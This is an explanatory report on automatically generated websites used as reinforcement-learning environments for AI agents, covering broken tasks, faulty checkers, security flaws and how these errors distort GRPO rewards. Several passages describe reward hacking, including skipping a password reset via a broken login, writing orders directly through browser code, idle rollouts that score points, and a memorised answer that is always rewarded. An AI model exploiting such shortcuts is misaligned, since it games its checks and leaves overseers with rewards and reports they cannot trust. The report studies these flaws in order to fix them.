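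In every row of the table, the functional score is lower than the data display score. The same is true of all 16 combinations of tool and model that Lu and colleagues tested, probably because displaying a price takes one line on one page, while selling the book requires several pages and the stored data to be consistent. This is a problem for training environments because an agent's tasks usually depend on the operations that score lowest. InfiniteWeb has the smallest gap of the four GPT-5 tools, at about 13 percentage points versus 20 to 26 for the others. Its shared description and its tests of task-related code could explain the smaller gap, although its own developers ran the comparison.

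The sites in this benchmark are also fairly small. Those built by DeepSeek-V3 averaged eight files and 315 lines of code, so models may score lower on larger sites.

Two benchmarks from June 2026 found a similar gap between appearance and behaviour. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* (2026) tested six models on 103 web pages with 871 actions, such as clicks, and found that the pages looked much better than they worked. Each page was a single file, so clashes between separate pages can't explain the result. Models evidently also have trouble connecting the controls on one page to the right behaviour. *I-WebGenBench* (2026) had models write interactive web applications for 201 tasks based on scientific papers. The models reliably produced applications that compiled and looked complete, but had difficulty making them respond coherently. This benchmark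 didn't test any of Anthropic's Claude models, so its results don't cover all frontier models.

*WebGen-R1* (2026), which trains a model to build websites, separately measures the percentage of sites that render without an error and the percentage that pass checks such as clicking buttons and submitting forms.

Results for larger applications vary widely. AfterQuery's *App-Bench* tests whether coding tools can build a complete application from one prompt, without human edits, for fields such as healthcare and finance. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 scored 67.5%, Codex with GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 38.4%, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero. The benchmark has only six tasks, too few to rank the tools reliably.

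### How finished applications fail

*app.build* (Kniazev, Kravchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail than benchmark scores do about what goes wrong in generated applications. It describes applications from a system run by the software company Databricks. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote each application in stages, and automatic checks sent errors back for repair after each stage. People then tried out 30 of the applications. Three didn't start, and five started but didn't do what the prompt specified. The other 22 were usable, and nine of those passed every check that applied.

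Kniazev and colleagues describe six kinds of failure:

- The application doesn't load, or it is incomplete.
- It loads, but shows a generic template or implements the wrong thing.
- The browser blocks images or other media because of the site's security settings.
- Buttons and other controls have no code attached to them.
- Stored data disappears when the user refreshes the page, filters don't work, or the login fails.
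- The model combines ready-made interface components incorrectly, and the application crashes.

All of these have obvious equivalents in a bookstore, and they occurred despite the automatic checks.

A generated application can start and still be only a placeholder. Of 90 applications by gpt-oss-120b, 43% started, but only 30% started and did roughly what the prompt requested. Many of those that started but fell short were "Under Construction" pages. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, a larger open model, the figures were 87% and 70%. A developer who checked only that each site loaded would have kept these placeholders as training environments.

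Faults in stored data are harder to notice. When Kniazev and colleagues turned off the automatic tests of the server code, the share of usable applications, meaning those that started and roughly matched the prompt, rose from 73% to 80%. But the share that passed the check for viewing and editing records fell from 90% to 60%. The records check covered only about 20 applications, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it fits what the tests caught elsewhere. In a plant-care application, for example, the tests showed that the database lacked foreign keys, which are rules that tie one record to another, such as an order to an existing customer. The system then repaired the code.

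Results also varied with the kind of application, and those that managed one type of record did best. Some very simple applications failed because the model built too much, including a database for what should have been a static birthday card. The most complex applications, with several types of record and their own business rules, more often had broken controls or inconsistent data. A bookstore with books, customers, carts and orders belongs in this group.

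### Security flaws

Generated applications also have many security flaws. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 applications, nearly all of them websites, that people had built almost entirely with Claude Code or the website builder Lovable. They audited 200 that were live on the internet and found 1,186 vulnerabilities. Of the audited applications, 91% had at least one vulnerability, and about two thirds of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity. The most common type was broken access control, which lets users see or change things they shouldn't.

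More than half of the vulnerabilities arose because the code broke a security rule that the user had not mentioned in the request. Others resembled the inconsistencies between pages described above. In one application, the coding agent added a security check for new functions but left 11 older functions unprotected.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, asked coding agents to add 186 features to existing Python projects. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet implemented 57% of the features correctly, but only 11.8% both correctly and securely. Human programmers had once implemented each of these features insecurely, so the tasks were harder than average to complete securely. Newer models still make such mistakes. Deng and colleagues recreated the circumstances behind 70 of their vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.6-Terra reintroduced the flaw in 26% of runs. The rate fell to 11%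 when the prompt also asked for production-ready code.

Most of these security flaws are irrelevant to an agent in a sealed practice site. Suppose a customer of the bookstore can read other people's orders by changing a number in the web address. This would be a serious breach on a live site. In training, the customers are fictional and an agent buying a paperback has no reason to open the page, so the flaw doesn't affect the reward.

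Some security flaws do affect ordinary tasks, however. SQL injection, for instance, becomes possible when a program pastes a user's text directly into a database command:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM books WHERE title = '" + title + "'"
```

An attacker can use this flaw to run their own commands. An ordinary search for *Gulliver's Travels* also fails, because the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the title. If a task requires the agent to find that book by its title, the flaw can prevent the agent from completing the task.

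A flaw can also give an agent a reward it hasn't earned. In one application that Deng and colleagues audited, the login function contained a note to add the password check later and admitted anyone who entered a registered email address. Suppose an agent's task is to reset a forgotten password and log in, and the checker only tests whether the login succeeded. The agent could skip the reset, type any password and still receive full reward.

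Whether such a shortcut matters depends on the actions available to the agent. InfiniteWeb's sites keep their data in the browser, where a person with developer tools could write a completed order by hand. An agent that can only use the controls on the page cannot do this, but one that can run its own code in the browser could create the order without visiting the shop.

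## How many generated environments and tasks are broken

Published estimates of the share of broken tasks in generated environments range from about 5% to 57%. Some systems write better environments than others, but researchers also used different methods, and some measured sites straight from the model while others measured sites they had already debugged.

### Ways of measuring

The simplest method is to count defects, but this requires a rule for what counts as one defect. Chenghao Zhang and colleagues merge two reports if the defect type, location and affected object are all the same, so a wrong price that appears on three pages could count as three defects.

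People can also attempt the tasks. This is slow, and a person may fail simply because they overlooked a working button.

A language model can inspect the code much faster, but it misses defects and reports some that don't exist. Chenghao Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,286 defects by hand in 80 unrepaired sites, about 16 per site. A single GPT-4 inspector found two thirds of them, and 22% of the defects it reported were not real. Newer inspectors should do better.

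Many projects that generate coding environments use a weaker test, according to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026). They run the code in a sandbox or against unit tests and discard whatever crashes or times out. An online bookstore that displays "order placed" without saving the order would pass a test that only checks for crashes.

### Bounded trace analysis

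The search that Chenghao Zhang and colleagues use to decide whether a task is feasible is called bounded trace analysis. A trace is a sequence of actions, and the search is bounded because it stops after a fixed number of steps. In simplified form:

```python
def analyse(start, limit):
    frontier, seen = [start], {start}
    for step in range(limit + 1):
        next_frontier = []
        for state in frontier:
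            if checker(state) == 1:
                return "executable"
            for action in available_actions(state):
                new = perform(state, action)
                if new not in seen:
                    seen.add(new)
                    next_frontier.append(new)
        frontier = next_frontier
    return "blocked"
```

A state is the current page together with everything the site has stored. Suppose the task is to buy a book under $20:

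1. The program starts on the home page and runs the checker, which returns 0 because there is no order yet.
2. It tries every available action on that page, such as searching or opening the cart, and keeps each state that it has not seen before.
3. It runs the checker on each of these new states, then tries every action from them, and so on.
4. If one of the states contains a completed order for a $15 paperback, the checker returns 1 and the task counts as executable.
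5. If no state passes the checker within the step limit, the task counts as blocked.

If the add-to-cart button doesn't work, clicking it leads back to a state the program has already seen. The cart stays empty on every route, so the task counts as blocked. The full version also records what each action did, which helps the researchers trace the failure to a defect.

The search needs a limit because the number of action sequences grows very fast with their length. With 20 actions on every page, there are 160,000 sequences of four actions and about 10 trillion sequences of ten. Skipping repeated states removes many of these, but still leaves too many to search without a limit.

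The search limit can make a long task look impossible. Chenghao Zhang and colleagues limit training episodes to 40 steps and use the same symbol for the search limit, so the search probably stopped at 40 steps too. An order for 15 different books would exceed that limit if each book took three actions to find, open and add to the cart. Text fields cause a separate problem, because a program can try only some of the words a person might type.

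The search also relies on the checker, so it tests only whether an agent can obtain the reward, which may be possible even if the shop can't take orders.

### Unchecked websites

The most direct evidence on unrepaired environments comes from Chenghao Zhang and colleagues, who had an unnamed language model generate 500 sites with 6,842 tasks for shops, banks, schools and similar settings. The average site had 12.4 defects, 4.9 of which blocked tasks. A search found a working sequence of actions for only 48.6% of tasks, so about seven of the 14 tasks on a typical site were blocked.

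They had also used this search to guide their repairs, which could have biased its results. To check for this, they wrote a second search program that tried actions in a different order, and they replayed some of the tasks themselves. The second program found 46.1% of tasks feasible, and the replays gave 44.8%, both close to the original figure.

The original search gives a fair estimate of the overall feasibility rate but is less reliable for individual tasks. Both of the other methods rejected 12.4% of the tasks it had marked as feasible. The overall rate fell by less than this implies, so the original search had probably also rejected some tasks that worked.

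People succeeded at 36.9% of the tasks. This is lower than the replay figure, perhaps because someone new to a site has to work out the steps as well as carry them out. The human figure is hard to interpret because it fell to 27.2% after a round of simple automatic checks and repairs, even though the share of feasible tasks rose to 53.2%. The paper gives no reason for the fall.

In the same study, 18.7% of actions that should change stored data, such as placing an order, produced data that broke one of the site's own rules. The study's system uses a language model to propose these changes while the site is running, so this rate may not apply to sites made of ordinary code.

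### Why bug counts mislead

A site with more bugs can have fewer blocked tasks. The clearest example is a comparison by Wang and colleagues between Agent World Model, their system for generating databases and functions with GPT-5, and EnvScaler, a similar system from another group. They do not name EnvScaler's generating model. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each inspected a sample of 100 environments:

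| Measure | Inspector | Agent World Model | EnvScaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments with bugs | GPT-5.1 | 74% | 88% |
| Environments with bugs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83% | 83% |
| Bugs per environment | GPT-5.1 | 4.13 | 1.82 |
| Bugs per environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.70 | 2.21 |
| Blocked tasks | GPT-5.1 | 14.0% | 57.1% |
| Blocked tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.5% | 46.8% |

By GPT-5.1's count, Agent World Model has more than twice as many bugs per environment as EnvScaler but only a quarter as many blocked tasks. Its environments are also longer, averaging 1,985 lines of code against EnvScaler's 662, so it has fewer bugs per thousand lines (2.1 against 2.7).

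Wang and colleagues note that a bug may affect only a few functions or unusual uses. In the websites that Chenghao Zhang and colleagues studied, nonsensical values were among the most common defects. Missing controls and steps were rarer, but they were the most likely to block a task.

Missing code may matter as well as bugs, because a missing function blocks every task that needs it. GPT-5.1 rated the completeness of EnvScaler's sets of functions at 2.89 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.65 for Agent World Model, which generates the tasks first and then writes the functions to support them.

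Several defects can also block a single task at once. Chenghao Zhang and colleagues describe a shop where the task was to buy a wireless mouse for less than $30. The cart page was missing, the mouse had two different prices, the add-to-cart button didn't save anything, and no checkout button could mark the order as placed. Fixing the cart page alone would have removed one defect, but the task would still have been impossible.

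Claude's and GPT-5.1's bug counts differed considerably. Claude found about a third fewer bugs than GPT-5.1 in Agent World Model but about a fifth more in EnvScaler, so Agent World Model had 2.3 times as many bugs as EnvScaler by GPT-5.1's count but 1.2 times as many by Claude's. Their completeness scores also differed, with Claude giving Agent World Model an almost perfect 4.98. Their results for blocked tasks were much closer, and both put EnvScaler's rate at about four times Agent World Model's. This agreement makes the ranking on blocked tasks fairly convincing, even though Wang and colleagues were comparing their own system with a competitor.

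Agents' attempts provide a rough check on these estimates. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also tried Agent World Model's tasks, and the published results imply that at least one of them succeeded on about 68%. If those successes were judged correctly, at most 32% of the tasks were blocked. On tasks that needed only one to three function calls, both models failed 15% of the time, close to the inspectors' estimates.

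Failures on longer tasks are weaker evidence that the tasks are broken, because the tasks may just be hard. For example, two agents scored 7% and 14% on InfiniteWeb's tasks, although people judged nearly all of a sample of those tasks to be sound.

Generated environments look much more reliable when judged by runtime errors alone. Only about 4% of training rollouts in Agent World Model ran into an environment error, but this figure leaves out bugs that return a wrong value without an error message.

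### Stronger generating models

Code that runs more often doesn't necessarily come with fewer buggy environments. Wang and colleagues tested their system with three generating models, using 100 environments for each:

| Generating model | Environment code ran | Environments with bugs | Bugs per environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 83% | 2.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 89% | 2.11 |
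| Qwen3.5-122B | 77.0% | 100% | 3.82 |

The two results for Claude are compatible because the test of whether the code ran was basic. The system started each environment, checked that it responded and asked it to list its functions. These checks don't show whether, for example, a function for placing orders saves the right book. The system also accepted a database if fewer than 10% of its tables or sample records caused errors, so its design allowed some faults.

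Claude's environments had fewer bugs on average than GPT-5's, though slightly more of them had at least one (89% compared with 83%). With only 100 environments per model, that difference could easily be chance. The GPT-5 figures also match those from the Claude inspector in the earlier comparison, so Claude apparently inspected its own code here. Wang and colleagues don't report how many tasks were blocked for each of the three models, which would have been a better basis for choosing between them.

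### Human checks of debugged sites

Sites do much better once a coding agent has tested and debugged them. Chae and colleagues asked four graduate students to check sites and tasks from VeriEnv, their system for copying real websites with GPT-5.2. The students judged 90% of the tasks to be executable and 76% of the checkers to be correct. Site functions worked in 90% of cases overall:

| Site function | Worked correctly |
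|---|---|
| Search | 81% |
| Filters | 88% |
| Signup | 94% |
| Login | 95% |
| Navigation | 100% |
| Forms | 100% |

Search had the lowest rate, which is a problem for an environment like the bookstore, where most tasks begin with a search. Checkers were most often wrong because resets filled the database with different random data, so the stored answer no longer matched the site.

These percentages are imprecise because the sample contained only about 30 different instances (each student judged 15, and two students judged each instance). A rough 95% confidence interval for the share of correct checkers runs from 58% to 88%. The students' agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

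The students presumably also saw only sites that ran. Chae and colleagues tried to copy 136 sites, and 39 failed, most often because of an incomplete setup, such as a missing startup script. A developer who pays for every attempt should count those failures too.

Ziyun Zhang and colleagues got a better result with InfiniteWeb. They had people check 100 tasks on sites that GPT-5 had written and then repaired using tests, and 95 of the tasks were clear and executable and had a correct checker. The equivalent figure for VeriEnv is between 66% and 76%, depending on how many of the non-executable tasks also had wrong checkers.

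Faulty checkers are common outside generated websites too. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents. A language model read each checker's code and wrote answers designed to expose mistakes. The audit counted a mistake only after running such an answer through the real checker. In 27 of 82 tasks (33%), the checker accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. Ordinary agents may receive wrong scores much less often, because they aren't trying to expose mistakes in the checker.

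### Comparing the figures

The feasible share of 48.6% describes sites before any repair, while VeriEnv's 90% and InfiniteWeb's 95% describe sites after debugging, so these figures can't be used to rank the three systems. Agent World Model's environments had also been through a round of automatic correction.

The papers also differ in what they count as a broken task. VeriEnv's students could reject a task because its wording was ambiguous, which a search program would not detect. InfiniteWeb counts a task as working only if it can be executed and its checker is correct. Agents in Agent World Model call functions directly, so its 11.5% to 14% of blocked tasks can't include any blocked by a dead button or a missing link. A website built on the same functions would probably have more blocked tasks.

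Only the study of 500 sites measures naive synthesis of websites directly, and the model that generated them is unknown. The models named in the other studies are all older than the best models of late 2026. A developer using one of the best models would probably get more than half of the tasks working without repairs, but none of these studies shows how many more.

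## How a bug on the site becomes a wrong reward

A broken page affects training only through the score. The training program doesn't receive the page itself, so it treats a 0 caused by a broken button the same as a 0 caused by the agent's mistake. What the agent learns depends on how the bug changes the scores within a group of attempts at the same task.

### Tasks that no agent can complete

Suppose the bookstore's checkout button does nothing. All eight rollouts of "buy a book under $20" then score 0, so the standard deviation of their scores is also 0. *ExTra* (2026) explains that standard GRPO sets every advantage to 0 in this case to avoid dividing by zero. The model therefore learns nothing from these rollouts.

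Blocked tasks still waste computing. In InfiniteWeb's training setup, eight rollouts of up to 15 steps each can use 120 steps on one blocked task each time it comes up. In Agent World Model, whose environments GPT-5 wrote, Zhaoyang Wang and colleagues found that each of their three agents left between 24% and 28% of its tasks unsolved throughout training. Model inspections had put the estimated share of blocked tasks at 11.5% to 14%, so perhaps half of the unsolved tasks were impossible and the rest too hard.

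With GRPO and a plain 0-or-1 reward, a blocked task gives no signal, because every rollout gets 0. The same researchers' claim that blocked tasks inject "systematically incorrect negative signals" is wrong in that case. But their own reward also gives 0.1 for partial completion and −1 for a badly formed function call. Suppose one rollout of a blocked task gets 0.1 and the other seven get 0. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale between 0.1 and 1, so the partial success gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone complete success would get.

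Blocked tasks can also mislead an agent trained with PPO, which compares each reward with a learned prediction. If earlier purchases have raised the prediction to 0.6, a score of 0 counts as about 0.6 below expectation, and training makes the agent's correct clicks less likely. Chenghao Zhang and colleagues, who used PPO, describe impossible tasks as a large source of misleading negative experience.

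### Correct rollouts that score 0

Many bugs affect only one route through a site. Suppose the bookstore's cart works, but its "Buy now" button displays "order placed" without saving an order. In a group of eight rollouts, four agents choose a suitable book and try to buy it, two through the cart and two with "Buy now". The other four buy a $35 atlas.

With accurate scoring, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1. But the checker finds only two orders for a cheap book, so the group gets the same advantages as any other group with two successes in eight.

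The advantages of the two "Buy now" rollouts drop from +1 to −0.58, the same as those of the rollouts that bought the atlas. The advantages of the two cart rollouts rise to +1.73, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves.

There is a shortcut for 0-or-1 rewards, which Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, use to study lucky guesses. If n₊ rollouts receive the reward and n₋ do not, the advantages are

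rewarded: √(n₋ / n₊)  unrewarded: −√(n₊ / n₋)

This gives the following results for a group of eight:

| What happened | Rewarded rollouts | Their advantage | Advantage of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct, accurate scoring | 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Four correct, a bug fails two of them | 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Four correct, a bug fails three of them | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Four correct, a bug fails all of them | 0 | none | 0 |
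| Four correct, two wrong ones also pass | 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| None correct, one wrong one passes | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

The agent can still learn something from the group in which a bug marks two correct rollouts as failures. The agent chose a cheap book only in the four correct rollouts. With accurate scoring, the advantages of those four add up to +4. With the bug, they add up to 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, or about +2.3, so training still encourages the right choice of book, though more weakly. But training also discourages the agent from using "Buy now". Avoiding that button is sensible on this site but would be a bad habit in other shops.

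Zhaoyang Wang and colleagues report a rollout in which an agent had to create a routine. The record of the agent's actions showed that it had succeeded, but the database looked the same before and after, so a program that only checked for a change would have scored the rollout as a failure. Their system avoided this error because a language model makes the final decision, using both the program's output and the record of actions.

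### Unfinished work that scores 1

A checker can also reward an agent that bought nothing:

```javascript
// checkout.html: runs as soon as the page opens
orders.push({ bookId: 12, price: 15, status: "draft" });

// checker: ignores the status
return orders.some(order => order.price < 20) ? 1 : 0;
```

The site saves a draft order when the checkout page opens, and the checker counts the draft as a purchase. Suppose none of the eight agents buys a book, but one puts a $15 paperback in the cart, opens the checkout page and stops. With accurate scoring, all eight would get a reward of 0, and the group would provide no training signal. With this checker, the unfinished rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight with 0-or-1 rewards.

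Part of that size comes from dividing by the standard deviation. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) uses a version of GRPO without this step, in which the advantage is the reward minus the mean. The unfinished rollout would then get 0.875, compared with 0.5 for a success in an evenly split group. Its advantage would still be larger, but by a factor of 1.75 instead of 2.65.

In the opposite kind of mistake, the actions look right but the data are wrong. In another of Zhaoyang Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent had to add a session to an existing event. After a misleading error, it created a duplicate event and added the session to that. Each function call succeeded, so a judge that saw only the agent's actions could easily have passed the rollout, but the database showed that the original event hadn't changed.

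### A misunderstanding that the site and checker share

The errors so far arise because the site and the checker are inconsistent, or because the checker tests too little. A site and checker can also contain the same mistake, especially if the same model wrote both.

If the model reads "remove the duplicated books" as removing every copy, then on the wish list with two copies of *Emma* and one of *Dracula*, the site's "Remove duplicates" button deletes both copies of *Emma*, and the checker expects only *Dracula* to remain. An agent that presses the button scores 1, while an agent that correctly deletes one copy of *Emma* by hand scores 0. The task would still count as feasible, because a search for actions that earn the reward would find that pressing the button works.

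Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured a similar effect in ordinary programming. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, solve Python exercises, and kept solutions that ran but gave wrong answers. Tests that the models wrote before any code caught 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests they wrote after the faulty code. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help. Both rates are low partly because the researchers selected faults that were hard to detect. The figures can't be applied directly to websites, but a checker that a model writes after seeing a faulty site could easily inherit the fault.

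Developers often judge generated tests by whether they pass and how much of the code they cover. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that a test with the wrong expectation does well on both measures, because it passes on the faulty code and covers it.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, describe a related problem with generated tasks for agents that use computers: if one coding agent both prepares the example of a completed task and writes the checker, the checker tends to repeat the agent's construction steps instead of testing whether the task is done. Their system therefore uses two agents, and the one that writes the checker can't see the other's code. This stops it from copying a mistake in the code, but two agents running on the same model could still misread an instruction in the same way.

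### Resets that change the data

GRPO compares rollouts that should all start from the same state, so the environment has to restore the original data after each rollout. This reset can fail in two ways.

It can create new data. Generated sites often fill their catalogues with random values, which are repeatable only if the program starts its random number generator from the same number, called the seed:

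```python
def reset():
    clear_catalogue()
    # missing: random.seed(7)
    for title in NOVELS:
        save_book(title, price=random.randint(5, 40))
```

Resets like this caused the most common checker error in VeriEnv. One of Chae and colleagues' tasks is to find the cheapest apartment listed in Columbus, Ohio. When the system creates the task, a program looks up the answer, "Reed-Hill Apartments", and the checker stores it. If a later reset changes the prices so that another apartment is the cheapest, an agent that correctly reads the page scores 0.

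Suppose a bookstore site has 50 novels, and the stored answer to "Which novel is cheapest?" is *Emma*. If each reset draws new prices, the correct answer matches the stored one only about once in 50 attempts. The only policy that always earns the reward is to answer "*Emma*" whatever the prices are, and GRPO would reinforce that policy if an agent discovered it.

Chae and colleagues train their agent to imitate only rollouts that pass, which limits the harm. A false negative removes a useful example from training but doesn't discourage correct behaviour. They also found that running the lookup program again reliably detects and corrects these errors.

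A reset can also leave old data in place. Suppose the bookstore keeps its orders between rollouts, and the agent attempts the task in eight rollouts, one after another. The first two fail, the third buys a suitable book, and the last five do nothing. The checker finds that order in the third rollout and every later one, so six rollouts score 1. The third rollout and the five idle ones each get an advantage of +0.58, while the first two get −1.73.

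Full resets can be slow, so developers have a reason to avoid them. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes training on phones, where a full reset takes several minutes. Between tasks, the system usually just returns to the home screen, so changes to files can carry over. It does a full reset periodically, partly because leftover changes could make some tasks trivial.

Websites are easier to reset, particularly when each rollout has its own copy of the database, as in Agent World Model. But the database is only part of an environment's state. *BunshinRL* (2026) notes that copying files doesn't capture what a running program holds in memory, and that restarting the program and repeating the same actions may give a different result because of timing or background activity.

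### Partial credit on inconsistent sites

A dense reward depends on more of the site's data than a single check at the end, so more bugs can affect it. Chenghao Zhang and colleagues' wireless-mouse shop is a good example. Their reward gives 1 point for completing a task and up to 0.5 for progress, and takes away 0.01 for each step. On the repaired site, progress has five conditions:

1. the agent has visited the mouse's page;
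2. the price is below $30;
3. the stored cart contains the mouse;
4. the checkout form is valid;
5. the order is marked as placed.

Suppose the conditions count equally and the same checker runs on the unrepaired site. Visiting the page earns 0.1. The price is $24.99 in the search results but $34.99 on the product page, so the second condition earns another 0.1 or nothing, depending on which price the checker reads. The "Add to cart" button doesn't update the stored cart, so an agent that correctly clicks it loses 0.01 and gains nothing, the same result as a random click.

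### A generated newsletter checker

The restaurant newsletter checker that Ziyun Zhang and colleagues print in full shows how several of these errors can combine. In simplified form, with new names:

```javascript
const attempt = read("attempt");         // saved when the agent submits the form
const confirmed = read("confirmation");  // saved when the site confirms
const record = subscriptions.find(s => s.id === attempt?.subId);

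const check1 = attempt && isTestEmail(attempt.email) && attempt.weekly; // 0.35
const check2 = record && record.email === attempt.email;                // 0.30
const check3 = confirmed?.subId === attempt?.subId;                     // 0.35
```

The third check has a bug. If the agent does nothing, the site saves neither an attempt nor a confirmation. In JavaScript, `?.` returns `undefined` when there is nothing to read, and two `undefined` values are equal, so the check passes and the idle agent scores 0.35.

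Bugs on the site would change the scores further:

| Rollout | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sign-up, working site | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Agent does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Agent forgets to tick "weekly specials" | 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Correct sign-up, site doesn't save the subscription record | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Correct sign-up, site doesn't save the confirmation | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.65 |
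| Correct sign-up, site doesn't save the attempt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A bug at the first check does the most damage because the other two checks also use the saved attempt. If the site saves the subscription and the confirmation but not the attempt, a correct sign-up scores 0, which is lower than the score for doing nothing. In a group with four correct and four idle rollouts, the correct ones then get −1 and the idle ones +1, whereas accurate scoring would reverse the signs.

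On a working site, the faulty third check often does no harm. If four rollouts score 1.00 and four idle ones score 0.35, the advantages are still +1 and −1, because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. A reviewer who tests the checker with a correct sign-up would also see a perfect score. It isn't clear how many of InfiniteWeb's other checkers contain the same mistake. Requiring a saved confirmation before comparing the two values would fix this checker.

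### Why long tasks suffer more

The calculation for a site's functions also applies to the steps of a task. If a task needs k steps and each works independently with probability q, the whole task works with probability

q^k

If each step works 95% of the time, a five-step task works 77% of the time, a ten-step task 60%, and a 20-step task 36%. At 99% per step, a 20-step task works 82% of the time.

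These steps should be different functions of the site, not individual clicks, because a "next page" button that works once will probably work ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used about seven different functions per task in Agent World Model. With 11.5% to 14% of tasks blocked, this would imply that each function works about 98% of the time.

The steps on a real site are not independent. If ten steps all depend on one shared file that is correct 95% of the time, and nothing else can go wrong, the task works 95% of the time, instead of the 60% expected if each step failed independently. Alternative routes also raise the success rate, since an agent can complete the task if either the cart or "Buy now" works. But a step can fail because of an earlier one, for example if the checkout works with one book in the cart but crashes with two.

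Agents fail more often on long tasks. In Agent World Model, the share of tasks that both GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed rose from 15% for the shortest tasks to 69% for those that needed 11 or more function calls. However, long tasks would be harder even on a site without bugs.

Long tasks also make false positives more important. If an agent truly succeeds with probability p, and the checker passes a fraction f of its failures, the share of rewards that are deserved is

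p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

Jiamian Wang and colleagues apply a similar formula to lucky guesses. Suppose the checker wrongly passes 2% of failures. On a short task that the agent completes half the time, 98% of the rewards go to real successes. On a long task that it completes 2% of the time, only about half do. Because passes on the long task are rare, GRPO also gives each one a large advantage, including the wrong ones.

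## What wrong rewards do to learning

An agent trains on thousands of groups of rollouts, so a single wrong score changes very little. The damage depends on whether the errors cancel out over many groups or keep pushing the policy in the same direction.

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics questions and short programs, because researchers can find the right answers to these and measure how often a checker errs. Training on automatically checked answers is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

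### Random errors

A random error doesn't depend on what the agent did. The checker fails a fixed share of correct rollouts, the false negative rate (FNR), and passes a fixed share of incorrect ones, the false positive rate (FPR). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that with such errors the direction of learning depends on one number:

J = 1 − FNR − FPR

Statisticians call J Youden's index and use it to measure how well a test separates two groups. The argument has five steps:

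1. A correct rollout passes with probability 1 − FNR, so this is its average reward.
2. An incorrect rollout passes with probability FPR, so this is its average reward.
3. The difference between the two averages is J.
4. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every reward, which leaves the difference unchanged, and then divides by the standard deviation σ. On average, the advantage of a correct rollout is therefore J/σ higher than that of an incorrect one.
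5. If J is positive, training makes correct rollouts more probable. If J is zero, both kinds get the same average advantage and the policy drifts. If J is negative, incorrect rollouts get the higher advantage and the agent becomes worse.

Rad and colleagues also work out the speed. In the simplest version of their model, with one way to be right and one way to be wrong, the share of incorrect rollouts p changes at the rate

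dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Everything except J is positive, so J alone determines whether p falls or rises. The rate is zero when p = 1, because an agent that never succeeds gives training no correct rollouts to reinforce.

Take a bookstore checker that fails 30% of correct purchases and passes 10% of incorrect ones:

J = 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6

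If half of the rollouts are correct, the checker passes 40% of all rollouts. σ is then about 0.49, and the gap in advantage is 0.6/0.49, or about 1.22. With an accurate checker, the gap would be 1/0.5 = 2. The agent still learns to buy the right book, but at this success rate it learns at about 61% of the normal speed.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python exercises. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 problems and flipped the verdicts of the unit tests at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems at the first attempt. These are the averages of five runs after training:

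| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

A checker no better than a coin toss left the model's ability roughly unchanged, but one slightly worse than a coin toss destroyed almost all of it.

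Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J is positive, errors affect how fast the model learns but not how good it eventually becomes. Their experiment supports the claim about speed better than the claim about final quality. Training stopped after two passes through the problems, when the run with J = 0.7 was still 2.2 points behind the one with accurate scores. Many developers also penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. According to Rad and colleagues' analysis, training with such a penalty settles at a level that depends on J, so more training would not necessarily close the gap.

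False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. Rad and colleagues relate this to how quickly the last mistakes disappear late in training, but by their formulas for that stage, the run with false positives should do better. The standard deviation explains the result better. At the start, about 87% of attempts are wrong. If the checker passes 70% of those, most attempts get a reward, σ is about 0.44, and the gap J/σ is about 0.7. If it instead fails 70% of the correct attempts, very few get a reward, σ is about 0.19, and the gap is about 1.6. This calculation is only rough because it treats all problems as equally hard. But many web agents also start out failing most of their tasks, so false positives should do more harm in their training too.

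### Errors that an agent can learn to trigger

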